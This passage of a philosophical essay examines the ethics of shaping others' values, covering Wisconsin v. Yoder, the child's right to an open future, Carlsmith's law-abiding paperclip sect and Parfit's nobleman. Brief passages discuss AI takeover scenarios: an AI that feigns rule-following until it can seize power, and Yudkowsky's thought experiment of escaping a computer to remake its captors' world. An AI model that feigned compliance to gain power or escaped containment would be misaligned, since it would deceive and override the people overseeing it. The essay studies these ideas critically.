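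The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pressed Habermas on a similar point. Habermas agreed that someone who was entirely designed could not object to the design herself, because no version of her existed apart from it. He compared such a person to a golem, the artificial man of Jewish legend. But he said other people could still object, since nobody knows enough to make irrevocable decisions about the range of opportunities in another person's life.

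Bob is a person of this kind. You may well have been wrong about what would be good for him, but if you had left the boulder alone, it would have produced Alice with no knowledge of what would be good for her. Bob can never design you. That inequality is real, but it is small if he holds the machine and has the same rights as you. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* reports Michael Hauskeller's related worry that engineering people to be good puts them under someone else's will and makes them a means to morality. You did create Bob partly for what he would do with the machine. But people have had children to help on the farm, and those children were not slaves if their parents also loved them and let them leave.

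### Scanning a person and editing one

Planners who worked with ems could either choose which people to create or alter people who already existed. Suppose a company wants a programmer who loves programming. It can scan someone who already does, and the em will have the same values as her original. Or it can take a running em who would rather be painting and edit her until she loves code. Scanning the programmer alters nobody's values, but editing the painter is like breaking into Alice's house, even if the painter thanks the company afterwards. Alexander's fear that employers would control workers' reward centres is about editing, whereas most of the change in Hanson's em world comes from choosing whom to copy.

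But this line is less clear for software than for people. The company could save a scan of the painter, edit the file and run only the edited version, without ever altering a running mind. Yet the new programmer would remember a life of painting, and perhaps remember agreeing to the scan on condition that nobody tampered with it. If she is still the painter, the company has altered her against her will. If she is somebody new, the company has created her, but it has also broken its promise to the painter, who has her own grounds for complaint.

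The company could get much the same result without editing anyone. It could start a thousand copies of the painter, give each a different first month, keep the one who came to enjoy programming, and delete the rest. That would end the lives of 999 copies who may have wanted to go on living.

Carlsmith raises a similar difficulty about AI. Current training methods adjust a system repeatedly, and at some point it might have values of its own and not want them changed. If it can be wronged, further training might then be a form of brainwashing, even though developers sometimes say that they are creating a new agent (a Bob) rather than rewriting an existing one (an Alice).

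Carlsmith thinks altering a mind is sometimes permissible. Suppose a Nazi is about to kill five children, and you can stop him only with a dart that will permanently make him kind. Carlsmith thinks you may fire it, since you would have been permitted to shoot him dead. The dart is justified because the Nazi is about to commit murder, and a difference between his values and yours would not be enough to justify it.

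### Small groups with lasting power

None of these replies would excuse Lewis's Conditioners. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all deeply loyal to his regime. The dictator has created these people without altering anyone who already existed. They are glad to exist, and they make their own choices in the compatibilist's sense. If those facts were enough to excuse you for creating Bob, they would also excuse the dictator, but Carlsmith offers the case as an example of tyranny.

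One difference between you and the dictator is that you gave Bob the machine, while the dictator keeps his power and has chosen subjects who will never try to take it from him. Their support may be sincere, but it doesn't restrain him. He has probably also had to overrule other people alive at the time who wanted a say in what came after them, and they can call him a tyrant even if none of the copies ever does.

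If the population stays at eight billion and everyone lives to 100, 80 trillion people will live over the next million years. If 300 Conditioners chose the values of them all, each would in effect have chosen for more than 260 billion people. If everybody alive today voted on those values instead, there would still be 10,000 future people for each voter. A vote would be much fairer to the living, but Carlsmith notes that even a democratic and global process would involve very few people compared with those it affected. He thinks the same is true of Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, because it would start from the preferences of people alive now.

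Refusing to choose would not solve this. Carlsmith points out that the future's values would then depend on chance, natural selection and whoever else was still trying to influence them, and he sees no reason to think those people would have a better claim to do so. This is a good argument against treating inaction as innocent, but a much weaker one for letting a small group make its choices permanent, since the group could exert some influence and still let later people reverse it.

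Limits on power also keep most parents from being tyrants. A mother has a few children and perhaps twenty years to shape them. Grandparents, teachers and friends influence them in other directions. The children will probably outlive her and can discard much of what she taught. None of these limits requires an objective standard, and the Conditioners would have escaped them all.

Lewis hoped that belief in objective value would restrain rulers as well as the people they ruled. The belief might restrain a ruler who worried that he had misunderstood what was valuable, but a ruler who was certain he understood it perfectly would see little reason to let his descendants change their minds.

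## Amish schooling and a child's open future

Most parents have to share the shaping of their children with teachers, neighbours and friends. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether three Amish fathers could limit that outside influence by taking their children out of school early. The Amish are Christian communities known for travelling by horse and buggy and keeping apart from modern society. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy withdrew Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller, both 15, and Vernon Yutzy, 14, after they had finished eighth grade at public school. A county court convicted the fathers and fined them $5 each.

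According to Oyez Oyez Oh Yay, a website about court cases, the fathers believed that high school would endanger their own salvation and their children's, and that their church would censure them for allowing it. The trial court accepted that they were sincere but considered the attendance law a reasonable use of the state's power. Wisconsin's highest court sided with the fathers, as did the U.S. Supreme Court, by six votes to one.

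Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the state's interest in schooling everyone was strong but not absolute. Oyez Oyez Oh Yay reports that he also pointed to evidence that most Amish children became law-abiding adults who supported themselves. But his argument was mainly about what high school might do to their values. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mahmoud et al. v. Taylor et al* (2025) quotes this part of his opinion at length. High school would put Amish teenagers in "an environment hostile to Amish beliefs", under pressure to live as their classmates did, at an age when such pressure matters most. The danger was that they might come to want a different life; nobody suggested that the school would make them deny their faith or break one of its rules. The ruling therefore protected the parents' influence on their children against the high school's.

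Justice William O. Douglas objected that his colleagues had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the children's. He accepted the result for Frieda, who had testified about her own views, but dissented about the other two children, who had not. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) quotes Douglas's remark that a child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer", and his warning that cutting a child's education short might stunt the child's life.

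According to Morgan (1986), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, Justice Potter Stewart answered that nothing in the record showed that the children's religious beliefs differed from their parents'. This is a weak answer for Barbara and Vernon, because they didn't testify and so the record was unlikely to show a disagreement. But Douglas's proposal would mostly help teenagers who already want something their parents don't. A girl who had only ever wanted to farm and join the church would tell the judge so, and he couldn't know how much of her answer came from her parents.

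### Rights held in trust

In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg named the children's side of the dispute "the child's right to an open future". As Millum explains in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, adults have some rights that small children can't use, such as the right to choose a religion. Feinberg thinks that others must hold these rights in trust for a child until she can use them, and can violate them in advance. A baby of two months can't walk down the street, but anyone who cut off his legs would already have violated his right to do so later. Parents who prepare a child for only one way of life might likewise violate her right to choose another, years before she is ready to choose.

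Feinberg wrote that a boy educated for only one way of life might become a pious Amish farmer but would find it difficult to become an engineer or a doctor. Bandman is therefore puzzled that Feinberg did not think the Court's decision was mistaken. Feinberg agreed with Justice Byron White, who voted with the majority. As Feinberg read him, White thought the difference between eight and ten years of school was minor for the child but possibly crucial for the survival of the Amish. White said he would have seen the case differently if the parents' religion had forbidden all schooling.

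It is hard to believe both that two years of high school would make little difference to a teenager and that they could destroy her church. They could destroy it only by changing what many teenagers want, and what she comes to want matters enormously to her. Perhaps Feinberg meant that the two years would add little to what she knew. In that case he was comparing some lost lessons with the survival of a community, and leaving out the change in values that had worried the parents and the Court.

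Bandman adds that ninth and tenth grade are the usual route to the later grades and to college, so a teenager who misses them may lose much more than two years. He would replace the right to an open future with a right to develop, which includes care and enlightenment as well as freedom. He would let other people exercise this right on Barbara's behalf against her parents' wishes, and he argues that she and her parents might be grateful afterwards. But Barbara might have been just as grateful to her parents for keeping her on the farm if she had come to love it. Her gratitude would be as poor a guide to which choice was better as our gladness that the Greeks did not make their values permanent.

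### Two kinds of liberal

The political theorist William Galston attributes disagreement among self-described liberals about such cases to two strands in the liberal tradition, which *Two Concepts of Liberalism in Establishment Clause Jurisprudence* summarizes. One strand is founded on autonomy, meaning that people should direct their own lives and keep rationally examining themselves and their society. The other is founded on diversity, meaning that a liberal state should protect many ways of life, including some whose members don't care much for self-examination.

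Galston prefers diversity. *Liberal Pluralism*, Green's review of Galston's book of that name, explains that Galston does not think we can reduce all values to one or rank them completely. *After Autonomy*, another review, says he therefore denies that any single way of life is right, even a life of choosing for oneself. On this view, a farmer who never seriously considers leaving may live as well as someone who tries out three religions and settles on none.

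*Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* contrasts liberals who start from autonomy with those who start from toleration. Autonomy liberals tend to doubt that parents have an extensive right to withdraw children from state schooling, while toleration liberals tend to support one. When they consider *Yoder*, autonomy liberals see a girl of 15 whose parents are deciding what she will be able to become, while toleration liberals see a small community that compulsory high school might break up.

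Both sides can appeal to tolerance. One wants the state to tolerate the parents' decision to keep Barbara at home, while the other wants it to require the parents to tolerate what she hears at school. Forst's definition of toleration doesn't settle the disagreement, because toleration has to be justified by other reasons, and each side has its own.

According to Rousselière (2006), Galston tolerates non-liberal communities only if their members have a right of exit. Barbara's parents may bring her up as they think best, provided that she is free to leave. But that right is of little use to a woman of 20 who has no idea how anyone outside the community earns a living. Morgan reports White's point that many Amish children left the church when they came of age and then had to make their way in the larger world. This supports the parents' case, because it shows that their children could leave,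 but it also supports the state's, because those who left needed an education for something other than Amish life.

A diversity liberal who takes the right to leave seriously therefore has to call for some of the same schooling as an autonomy liberal. They would still disagree about its purpose. The diversity liberal wants Barbara to be able to leave, even if she never thinks about doing so, while the autonomy liberal also wants her to have considered whether to stay.

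### No upbringing is neutral

Every upbringing closes some options. A child who practises the violin for four hours a day can't spend those hours on gymnastics. Millum imagines a father who refuses to have his baby daughter baptized by a sect that only admits people baptized as infants, so she can never join it. Millum also imagines a mother who takes a job in another city, where her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. Both parents have reduced what their children can later choose, but it isn't plausible that either has violated their child's rights. Millum concludes that children have no right to the most open future possible.

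Parents can't solve the problem by not steering their child either. Feinberg suggests at one point that the state should ideally let the largest and most random assortment of influences act on a child. Millum replies that most people would criticize parents who neglected to shape their child's moral feelings, even if the parents said they wanted her to form her own character.

High school would have closed options for Frieda and the others too. The Court thought attending it would be a serious barrier to an Amish child joining the Amish community. Cory Anderson, who studies Amish demography at Penn State, used data covering about 90% of the Amish and found only 154 outsiders who had joined them over the past 70 or 80 years, even though the Amish don't turn people away. By that measure, other American parents close off an Amish life far more firmly than Amish parents close off an ordinary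 one. Few outsiders want to be Amish, largely because of how they were brought up.

The state also has values to pass on. White described Wisconsin as trying to kindle children's imagination and foster a spirit of free inquiry. Even Williams, who recommended this, did not consider it neutral. The U.S. Supreme Court's 2025 decision concerned a Maryland school board that introduced storybooks about sexuality and gender for young children, some celebrating same-sex marriage, and then stopped letting parents withdraw their children from the lessons. The Court ruled that parents of several faiths were entitled to have their children excused while the lawsuit continued. It relied on *Yoder*, which it said had never applied only to the Amish. The excused children would still be influenced, since their parents would go on teaching them about marriage at home.

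Someone who favors an open future can accept all this and protect only a child's capacity to revise her values. Millum describes a weak version of Feinberg's right that protects only the development of a child's capacities. A child needs to be able to walk, for example, but nobody has to give her access to every possible walk. This version would let Amish parents teach their faith as wholeheartedly as they liked, and most of them would count as Lewis's old birds, since they live by what they teach. It would forbid brainwashing a child so thoroughly that she could not think for herself.

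Millum does not expect this version to settle many disputes, because most philosophers already accept it. They disagree about which skills and options children should have and how far parents may shape their preferences. But being able to reconsider a way of life requires more than being able to walk does. Someone who reasons well might still never question farming if she has never heard of anyone doing anything else. To be able to revise her values, she needs to know something about other lives and have enough education to find out more.

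The three teenagers in *Yoder* probably had that much, after attending public school up to the eighth grade. It is less clear that every Amish child did. In Delaware in 1972, Amish children studied only reading, writing and arithmetic, and a teacher there said that their simple life required nothing more. Protecting the capacity to revise one's values is a good answer to the objection that no upbringing is neutral, because it doesn't require neutrality. But by that standard *Yoder* is a closer case than either Burger or Douglas thought, and it depends on what the teenagers already knew about the world they were giving up.

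### What it means that most stay

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish people live in North America and that at least 85% of Amish children join the church as young adults. The population doubles about every 20 years, because families are large and most children stay. Anderson also finds that about 85% of people born Amish stay, and thinks fewer have left in recent years.

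The figure does show that Amish parents lack the power of Lewis's Conditioners, whose descendants would never reject their upbringing. If 15% leave, about one Amish child in seven grows up to reject the life that her parents, church and neighbours all prepared her for.

A high retention rate can't show that the Amish who stay chose freely. Suppose that in one settlement 15 out of every 100 young people want to leave, and all 15 go. In another, 40 want to leave, but 25 of them stay because they can't face living apart from their families or don't know how they would support themselves. Both settlements would have a retention rate of 85%. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to ask the people who stayed what they had wanted and what they would have lost by leaving.

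Anderson adds that even those who leave tend to remain close to Amish populations. This may mean that they can keep up with their families, which would make leaving easier. It may also mean that they are not equipped to go far. Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* notes that the share who leave varies by community. Comparing communities that offer different amounts of schooling would be informative, although they probably differ in other ways too.

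In the first settlement, everybody who wants to leave does. A critic could still say that the 85 stay only because their parents taught them to want to. That is probably true of most of them, but it is equally true of the millions of Americans who have never considered becoming Amish. The critic needs to find something wrong with how Amish parents in particular influence their children, and the percentage who stay is not evidence of that.

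### Descendants who cannot leave

Feinberg, in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, holds that from our remote descendants' perspective, what we owe them is a matter of justice and of respect for their rights. Millum's main argument against a child's right to an open future, if it succeeds, would make it hard to extend that right to them. Millum says that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh says today that Bailu may borrow his pen, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday or would refuse tomorrow. A small child has no autonomy yet for others to respect. The argument would apply even more strongly to people who will be born in 500 years, since they don't exist yet.

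The argument works for pens, but some acts have effects that arrive much later. Someone who buries a bomb set to explode in 200 years wrongs the people it kills, although none of them has any rights today. Lock-in would be similar, because the harm would come when some later generation wanted to change its values and found that it couldn't. So one part of the open future carries over to remote descendants. They can object if we take away their ability to revise what we pass on, though they can't reasonably demand that we have no influence on them.

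Other parts don't carry over to remote descendants, because children already exist. Frieda would have been the same girl whether or not she went to high school, so she could later have complained that her father had made her life worse. Many remote descendants could not make that complaint about us, because if we had acted differently, they would never have been born (the non-identity problem). People also invoke the right to an open future against cloning and genetic selection, but they disagree considerably about how these interventions might threaten it, as *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* reports.

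Children can also object to their parents' plans, and parents have years to listen and change course. Frieda told a court what she wanted, and Douglas thought the other two children should have had the same chance. We can't ask the people of the year 3000 what they think of our plans for them. They will be able to respond only by undoing what we did, and only if we leave that possible.

The most important difference is that an Amish teenager who leaves can join a country with hundreds of millions of people who aren't Amish. A Pebblesorter who no longer wanted to sort pebbles would have nobody to join, because everyone else would still be sorting them. Galston can worry less about closed communities partly because there is a world outside them. If one generation fixed the values of all later generations, an autonomy liberal would object that later people could not revise their values, and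 a diversity liberal would object that only one way of life was left. The two would still disagree about a future of many closed communities that let people leave but taught their children so effectively that almost nobody did.

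## Law-abiding people who only want paperclips

Most people feel no need to stop the Amish from farming with horses. Carlsmith imagines a much odder minority, a sect of paperclip lovers that appears in the 1960s in a society much like ours and keeps growing. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulous about the law, but they mainly want to use their own money to make paperclips. Neighbours see neat stacks of boxes in their gardens and living rooms, and the richest members own whole warehouses.

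A standard thought experiment imagines an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and kills everyone to get the materials. The sect also wants only paperclips, but its members obey the law. At this stage few liberals would see a problem, since they already accept neighbours who collect stamps or listen to noise music. People can find the paperclips pointless and still think they have better reasons to leave the sect alone.

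The sect's members are then smarter, more productive and better coordinated than everyone else, and their work makes everyone richer and healthier. They have many children, buy more and more of the world's capital and gain political influence, always openly and through bargains that benefit both sides. Within a few decades they will be more powerful than all other groups combined. Carlsmith stipulates that they will never turn on anyone. Everyone else will keep what would seem a very generous amount of space today, but most of the future's resources will become paperclips.

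### Attack and waste

Carlsmith uses the case to separate the two fears he found behind people's worry about AI. One is that successors might attack us, and the other is that they might waste the future by filling it with things we consider worthless, even if they harm nobody. The fears are easy to confuse because the murderous AI would do both, but the sect would only waste the future.

Yudkowsky once asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine that slow-moving aliens had trapped him in a computer, and that he could escape and remake their world. To make this tempting, Yudkowsky gave the aliens something like factory farming. Carlsmith removes the suffering and imagines peaceful aliens who devote everything to paperclips. He thinks Fridman should mostly leave these aliens alone, though Fridman might move to another planet.

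Hanson's 2009 post *Prefer law to values* is mainly about the fear of attack. Hanson argues that if you had to retire to another country, you would want low prices and protection from theft, and you would be unlikely to consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. He recommends judging future robots in the same way. A commenter asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips. The comparison doesn't help much with that question, because a retiree only needs the country to suit her for the rest of her life. It leaves out hopes for the distant future, such as the hope that people will still be making music in a million years.

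In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson considers the fear that richer people will outbid our descendants. Different tastes can reduce this danger. If our descendants love sea views and richer people love mountain views, their wealth does our descendants little harm. But paperclips and concert halls both need metal, energy and space, so a sect that wants only paperclips would compete with everyone else for those resources.

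Matthew Barnett makes a similar distinction in a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He complains that "disempowerment" could describe both a world in which humans receive less than 1% of all income but live very well and one in which they are poor and oppressed.

### Meddling preferences

A meddling preference is a preference about what other people do in matters that are properly their own. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen gives the examples of most people wanting your walls to be white or wanting you to sleep on your back. He argues that you should be free to decide both for yourself.

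Sen showed that preferences about other people's choices cause problems even for a society that wants to respect everyone. Econlib retells his example, in which Mr. Prude and Mr. Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread. If each man decides about his own reading, society should rank nobody reading the book above Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it above nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so society's ranking is circular and no outcome is best. The circle disappears if society ignores each man's opinion about what the other reads. Liberals do roughly this when they tell the sect's neighbours to mind their own business.

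Under a theory that ranks whole worlds by happiness, a garden full of paperclips is a missed opportunity, and so is an evening of bad television. Carlsmith says a theory could in principle rank worlds only by whether people respect one another's boundaries, but that such theories are rare in practice.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, replies that utilitarians can respect private spheres because people value the freedom to do as they like at home. This would probably protect the sect's gardens, but it is less likely to protect its galaxies, where the sect's wish to be left alone would have to outweigh the vast numbers of happy lives that a utilitarian could create there instead of paperclips.

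### Twenty billion galaxies

Carlsmith thinks that turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be "a catastrophic waste of potential" even if everyone's rights were secure. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that about twenty billion galaxies are at stake. If the people outside the sect together kept only 1% of them, and were as numerous as today's population, they would have one galaxy for every 40 people.

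A woman who wanted a good life for herself, her children and her town would lose almost nothing, but if she thought that twice as many joyful lives would be twice as good, she would lose 99% of what she had hoped for. *Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay, proposes a compromise in which ordinary values, which take few resources to satisfy, would get the space near Earth, and values that can always use more would get the distant galaxies. The sect would upset this arrangement because it can always use more too, and the essay notes that AIs that wanted paperclips would drive up the price of stars. So the people with the most reason to call the sect's future a catastrophe are those who want to use just as much of the galaxies themselves.

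Carlsmith denies that resisting the sect would be self-defence, because distant galaxies are not ours. He compares the dispute to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land. In his view, what you may do to people depends on whether they are attacking you, not only on how much you stand to lose. You may kill five people who break into your house to kill you, if you have to. But if you are dying and can reach the hospital only by running over five people on the road, you may not do it. Like the people on the road, the sect's members are not attacking us.

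This is hard to reconcile with the view that the waste would be catastrophic. Some philosophers think the rule against harming innocent people gives way when enough is at stake, so that you might be allowed to kill one person to save a million but not to save five. Carlsmith admits in a footnote that the stakes in a large enough future could quickly pass any such threshold. If so, the loss of joy across twenty billion galaxies would justify attacking the sect.

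The best way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that lost joy counts towards the threshold as deaths do. The joyful people who might have lived in those galaxies will never exist, so they can't have a complaint, as the million people would if you let them die. The waste can still be a strong reason to compete with the sect. But someone who thinks that preventing a happy life is as bad as ending one can't give this reply.

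### Whether the sect would stay harmless

In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes lists reasons to doubt that boundaries would last. A ruthless agent can build the same reputation for following rules as a sincere one, then seize power once it can get away with it. New weapons might also make attack much easier than defence. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests that robbery would seem to pay when the value of the property, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the owner might produce with it. A sect that owned nearly everything might be able to steal the rest at very little cost.

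Carlsmith can assume in a thought experiment that the sect will keep obeying the law, but nobody could be so sure about real successors. Any group that owned most of the world might be able to ignore the law, which gives liberals a reason to limit the sect's share whether or not it wants paperclips. A limit adopted for this reason would have to apply to music lovers too.

Byrnes also asks how AIs could trust one another's promises if none can prove that it runs the code it shows. The researcher Carl Shulman answers that two AIs could openly build a third one from scratch to carry out their deal, then take turns handing it small amounts of their resources. The sect and its rivals might divide the galaxies this way, but only while both sides still had something to hand over.

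Another commenter, Q Home, asks how voluntary the sect's trades were if everybody could see where they were leading and most people didn't want that outcome. A farmer who sells the sect a field gets a good price, and refusing would change nothing because someone else would sell. Yet all the farmers might prefer that none of them sold. The sect has coerced nobody, but each farmer agreed only to a sale and not to the overall result, so the farmers could reasonably support a general limit on how much anyone can buy.

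Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objects to giving AIs with different values a large share of the future before we know what is right. He worries that our descendants might discover the correct moral theory after millions of years of study, but by then control only a small part of the universe. Dai thinks it would be safer to wait, since we could still share later. Carlsmith replied that a small group in power could use the same argument to exclude the rest of humanity. Dai answered that such a group would provoke conflict because others wouldn't trust it, and that arguably only humanity as a whole has shown it can sustain philosophical progress.

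This is a good reason not to give galaxies away in a hurry, but a weaker reason to stop the sect from buying what anyone else may buy. Stopping its members could provoke the kind of conflict that Dai wants to avoid, and they are part of the humanity whose collective thinking Dai trusts.

Some readers found the sect less alarming than Carlsmith did. One of them, oligo, pictures rival schools of paperclip lovers who still care about friends and sex, and doubts that their descendants would care about paperclips forever. Slimepriestess complains that paperclips are a misleadingly dull example, because strange minds might make things we could enjoy, much as Mozart might have liked electronic music. Both comments make the sect's future look better, but oligo's assumes the sect is human, and an AI whose love of paperclips never changed would be more worrying.

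### What opponents may do

Someone who dreads a future of paperclips can oppose it in several ways, from persuading the sect to using force against it. Liberal norms require little justification for persuasion and a great deal for force.

| Means | Do liberal norms allow it against a peaceful sect? | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Yes | The ordinary freedom to speak, which the sect shares |
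| Example | Yes | The ordinary freedom to live as one likes |
| Bequest | Yes, within general limits | The right to give away what one owns |
| Fair competition | Yes | The right to compete without fraud or force |
| Taxation | Yes, if the same rules apply to everyone | Public needs, poverty or the danger of concentrated power |
| Exclusion from power | No | Strong evidence that the sect would use power to end other people's rights |
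| Force | No | An attack or serious cruelty that people cannot stop by milder means |

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill says that people who lose a fair contest have no right to protection from the loss, and that society should interfere only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. So neither the sect nor music lovers could complain if the other group outworked them.

Bequests let people influence a future they won't see. Hanson thinks modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he suggests enforcing contracts so consistently that later generations would fear that breaking old ones could make the whole system collapse. A music lover could then leave her fortune to a trust that bought a galaxy and kept it for music. But if the trust lasted forever, later residents could never put the galaxy to another use, which is one reason to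 limit such bequests.

Carlsmith asks whether a state could tax rich paperclip lovers to help poor people who love staples, and leaves the question open. A tax on all large fortunes would be easier to defend than a tax on paperclips, which would express a meddling preference. Still, many liberal states subsidize opera and tax cigarettes, so in practice they are not entirely neutral about how people spend their money.

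Society has more freedom to regulate galaxies that nobody owns yet. A rule that reserved some of them for each way of life would take no property from the sect, though it would limit what the sect could claim later. It would have to pass before the sect could outvote everyone else.

Excluding the sect from power would mean taking votes from citizens who had broken no law. Declining to create new minds that love paperclips is easier to defend, because it takes nothing from anyone who exists. Carlsmith warns that everybody could obey the law while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared. People who care about these things need enough power to preserve them, so they have good reason to compete for it.

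### Suffering in private

Carlsmith's tolerance does not extend to cruelty. People may not torture their children in their own living rooms, nor may they torture minds that can suffer, if home computers can one day run them. Objecting to such torture is not meddling, because the victims have boundaries too.

Enforcing the rule would be difficult. To find a suffering mind, officials might have to inspect what every powerful computer was running, which would leave people with much less privacy. They could start with the largest machines, but this would help less as ordinary computers became able to run minds.

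Cruelty is also hard to define. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay, tailcalled, points out that parents decide what their children eat, send them to school and have them vaccinated. An appeal to boundaries alone doesn't clearly separate these things from abuse. People usually distinguish them by how much harm is done, but they disagree about harm. If the sect ran a paperclip factory with digital workers who were mildly bored for a thousand years, some people would want to close it and others would compare it to an ordinary job.

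### Successors who may not be conscious

The sect consists of human beings, but AIs with the same tastes might have no experiences at all. Carlsmith is still unusually open to tolerating them, whether or not they count as our descendants. He suspects that our concept of consciousness may not survive closer study, and worries that denying rights to beings without it may one day sound like denying rights to beings without phlogiston. He also imagines aliens who deny that humans are conscious in the sense they care about, because our minds lack some feature theirs have. We would want those aliens to leave us alone.

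A commenter called Paradiddle replies that Carlsmith conflates the claim that we might wrongly conclude that a conscious being isn't conscious with the claim that a being could deserve moral concern even if it really had no experiences. Paradiddle thinks the first claim is fairly common and finds the second hard to understand.

The alien example mostly supports caution, since humans are in fact conscious. Carlsmith's stronger argument for tolerating beings that feel nothing is that people need ways to cooperate with those whose values differ from their own, and cooperation can work whether or not the other party is conscious. People already keep contracts with companies, which have no feelings, though their owners and employees do. This argument gives us a reason to keep our agreements with an unconscious AI, but it does not show that anything we do could be bad for the AI.

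Many AI minds may care mainly about the outside world rather than their own mental states. A participant in the forum discussion *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI* thinks it would be bad to trample on their aims for that reason. Many people have aims like this too, such as a parent who wants her children to do well after she dies. But the parent is conscious, so her case doesn't show that an unconscious machine's aims matter.

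Whether the AIs are conscious also affects how bad their future would be. If they were conscious and enjoyed making paperclips, their galaxies would at least contain happy lives. Carlsmith gives consciousness much more weight when choosing what to build with his own resources than when deciding how to treat others.

Tolerating all such AIs would also create a practical problem. As tailcalled points out, someone could mass-produce the simplest kind of being whose boundaries others had to respect. If each one got space and a vote, whoever built them could make enough to win an election. Carlsmith would decide which beings qualify by how sophisticated they are, how far they act as agents and whether they would have been good cooperation partners in other circumstances, but he admits that this is only hand-waving so far.

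## Parfit's nobleman and how to weigh changing values

The paperclip sect's conflict is with people who live alongside it, but a similar conflict can arise within one life, when someone expects to end up with values they now reject. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian (later writers call him a nobleman) who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he asks her to promise that she never will, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who later asks her to revoke the document as "his corrupted later self".

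In middle age he does lose his ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document. Normally, anyone who has received a promise can cancel it. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. We make exceptions for people whose judgment is clouded, such as Odysseus when he hears the Sirens, but the nobleman is clear-headed. Parfit thinks his wife could still plausibly refuse, because she may believe she made her promise to a young man who no longer exists.

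This depends on Parfit's view that what matters in a person's survival is how much of their memory, character and intentions carries over. When little does, we can naturally speak of an earlier and a later self, much as historians divide Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) replies that the example is more complex than Parfit thinks, and that living in his world might be far harder than he allows. The wife's position is at least awkward, since she may have to wonder whether she is still married.

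Much of our reaction to the example also depends on its politics. Suppose a different young landowner believes great estates should stay whole, and fears that he will later change his mind and give his away. He signs a document to prevent this, and his wife promises never to release him from it. Twenty years later, after a famine, he begs her to let him give the land to the peasants. Few readers would want her to refuse. The two cases have the same structure, so the structure can't show that the earlier self should win. Most of us side with whichever self wants to help the peasants, so we are judging both cases by our own values.

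### Why present values might come first

Parfit borrows another example from Thomas Nagel. A young man values spontaneity, sex and frequent risks, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, wealth and status. If these were only tastes, he might sensibly plan for both, just as someone who expects to stop liking coffee might avoid buying a ten-year supply. But Parfit argues that if the man thinks his future values are contemptible, it would be irrational to give them the same weight as the values he now thinks justified.

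He may expect to grow wiser. But if he can predict a particular change of mind, and believes the new view will be better justified, he has in effect changed his mind already. He may also expect his judgment to get worse, like the poets Parfit mentions who choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected works.

A sceptic can ask why anyone should assume that their present values are right. Parfit finds this question hard, but he points out that if it undermines a person's confidence in those values, it supports giving weight to the values of everybody who is equally likely to be right, not only to the person's own future values. Likewise, modesty about our values gives us some reason to listen to our descendants, but just as much reason to listen to our ancestors or to people in other countries.

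### When the choice changes the chooser

The Russian's ideals will fade whatever he signs, but in other cases the choice itself changes what a person wants. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers someone who knows that they will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. They will regret either choice, so asking which one they would regret doesn't help.

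Bykvist argues that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to what is prudent. Suppose that if you married, you would rate marriage 6 and single life 8, and that if you stayed single, you would rate single life 3 and marriage 5. Either way, you would prefer the other life. But you would rate your own life 6 if married and 3 if single, so marriage is the better choice if only your views of the life you actually lead count.

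This is a sensible way to choose a life for yourself, although it assumes that we can compare the 6 with the 3. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes the underlying difficulty as finding a stable standard of well-being when that standard depends on unstable preferences. He also argues that we risk contradicting ourselves if people's preferences determine which of two lives is better for them, while their desires determine whether a life is good for them at all.

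### Pettigrew's weighted sum

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent years trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He knew that parenthood might change what he valued, and didn't know whether to consult the values he had or the ones he would acquire. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes consulting both. He treats a person as a group whose members are that person's past, present and future selves, and the present self chooses on behalf of the group. If each option has a certain outcome, the rule is:

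V(a) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(a)

Here *a* is an option, such as adopting, and *i* stands for one of the selves who would exist at some time if the person chose *a*. The utility uᵢ(a) measures how much self *i* values the outcome of *a*, and wᵢ is the weight that self *i* receives. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. To get V(a), the overall value of the option, we multiply each self's utility by its weight and add the results, as the sign Σ indicates. The person should choose the option with the highest V. If an option could turn out in several ways, Pettigrew calculates this sum for each outcome, multiplies it by the probability the present self assigns to that outcome, and adds the results.

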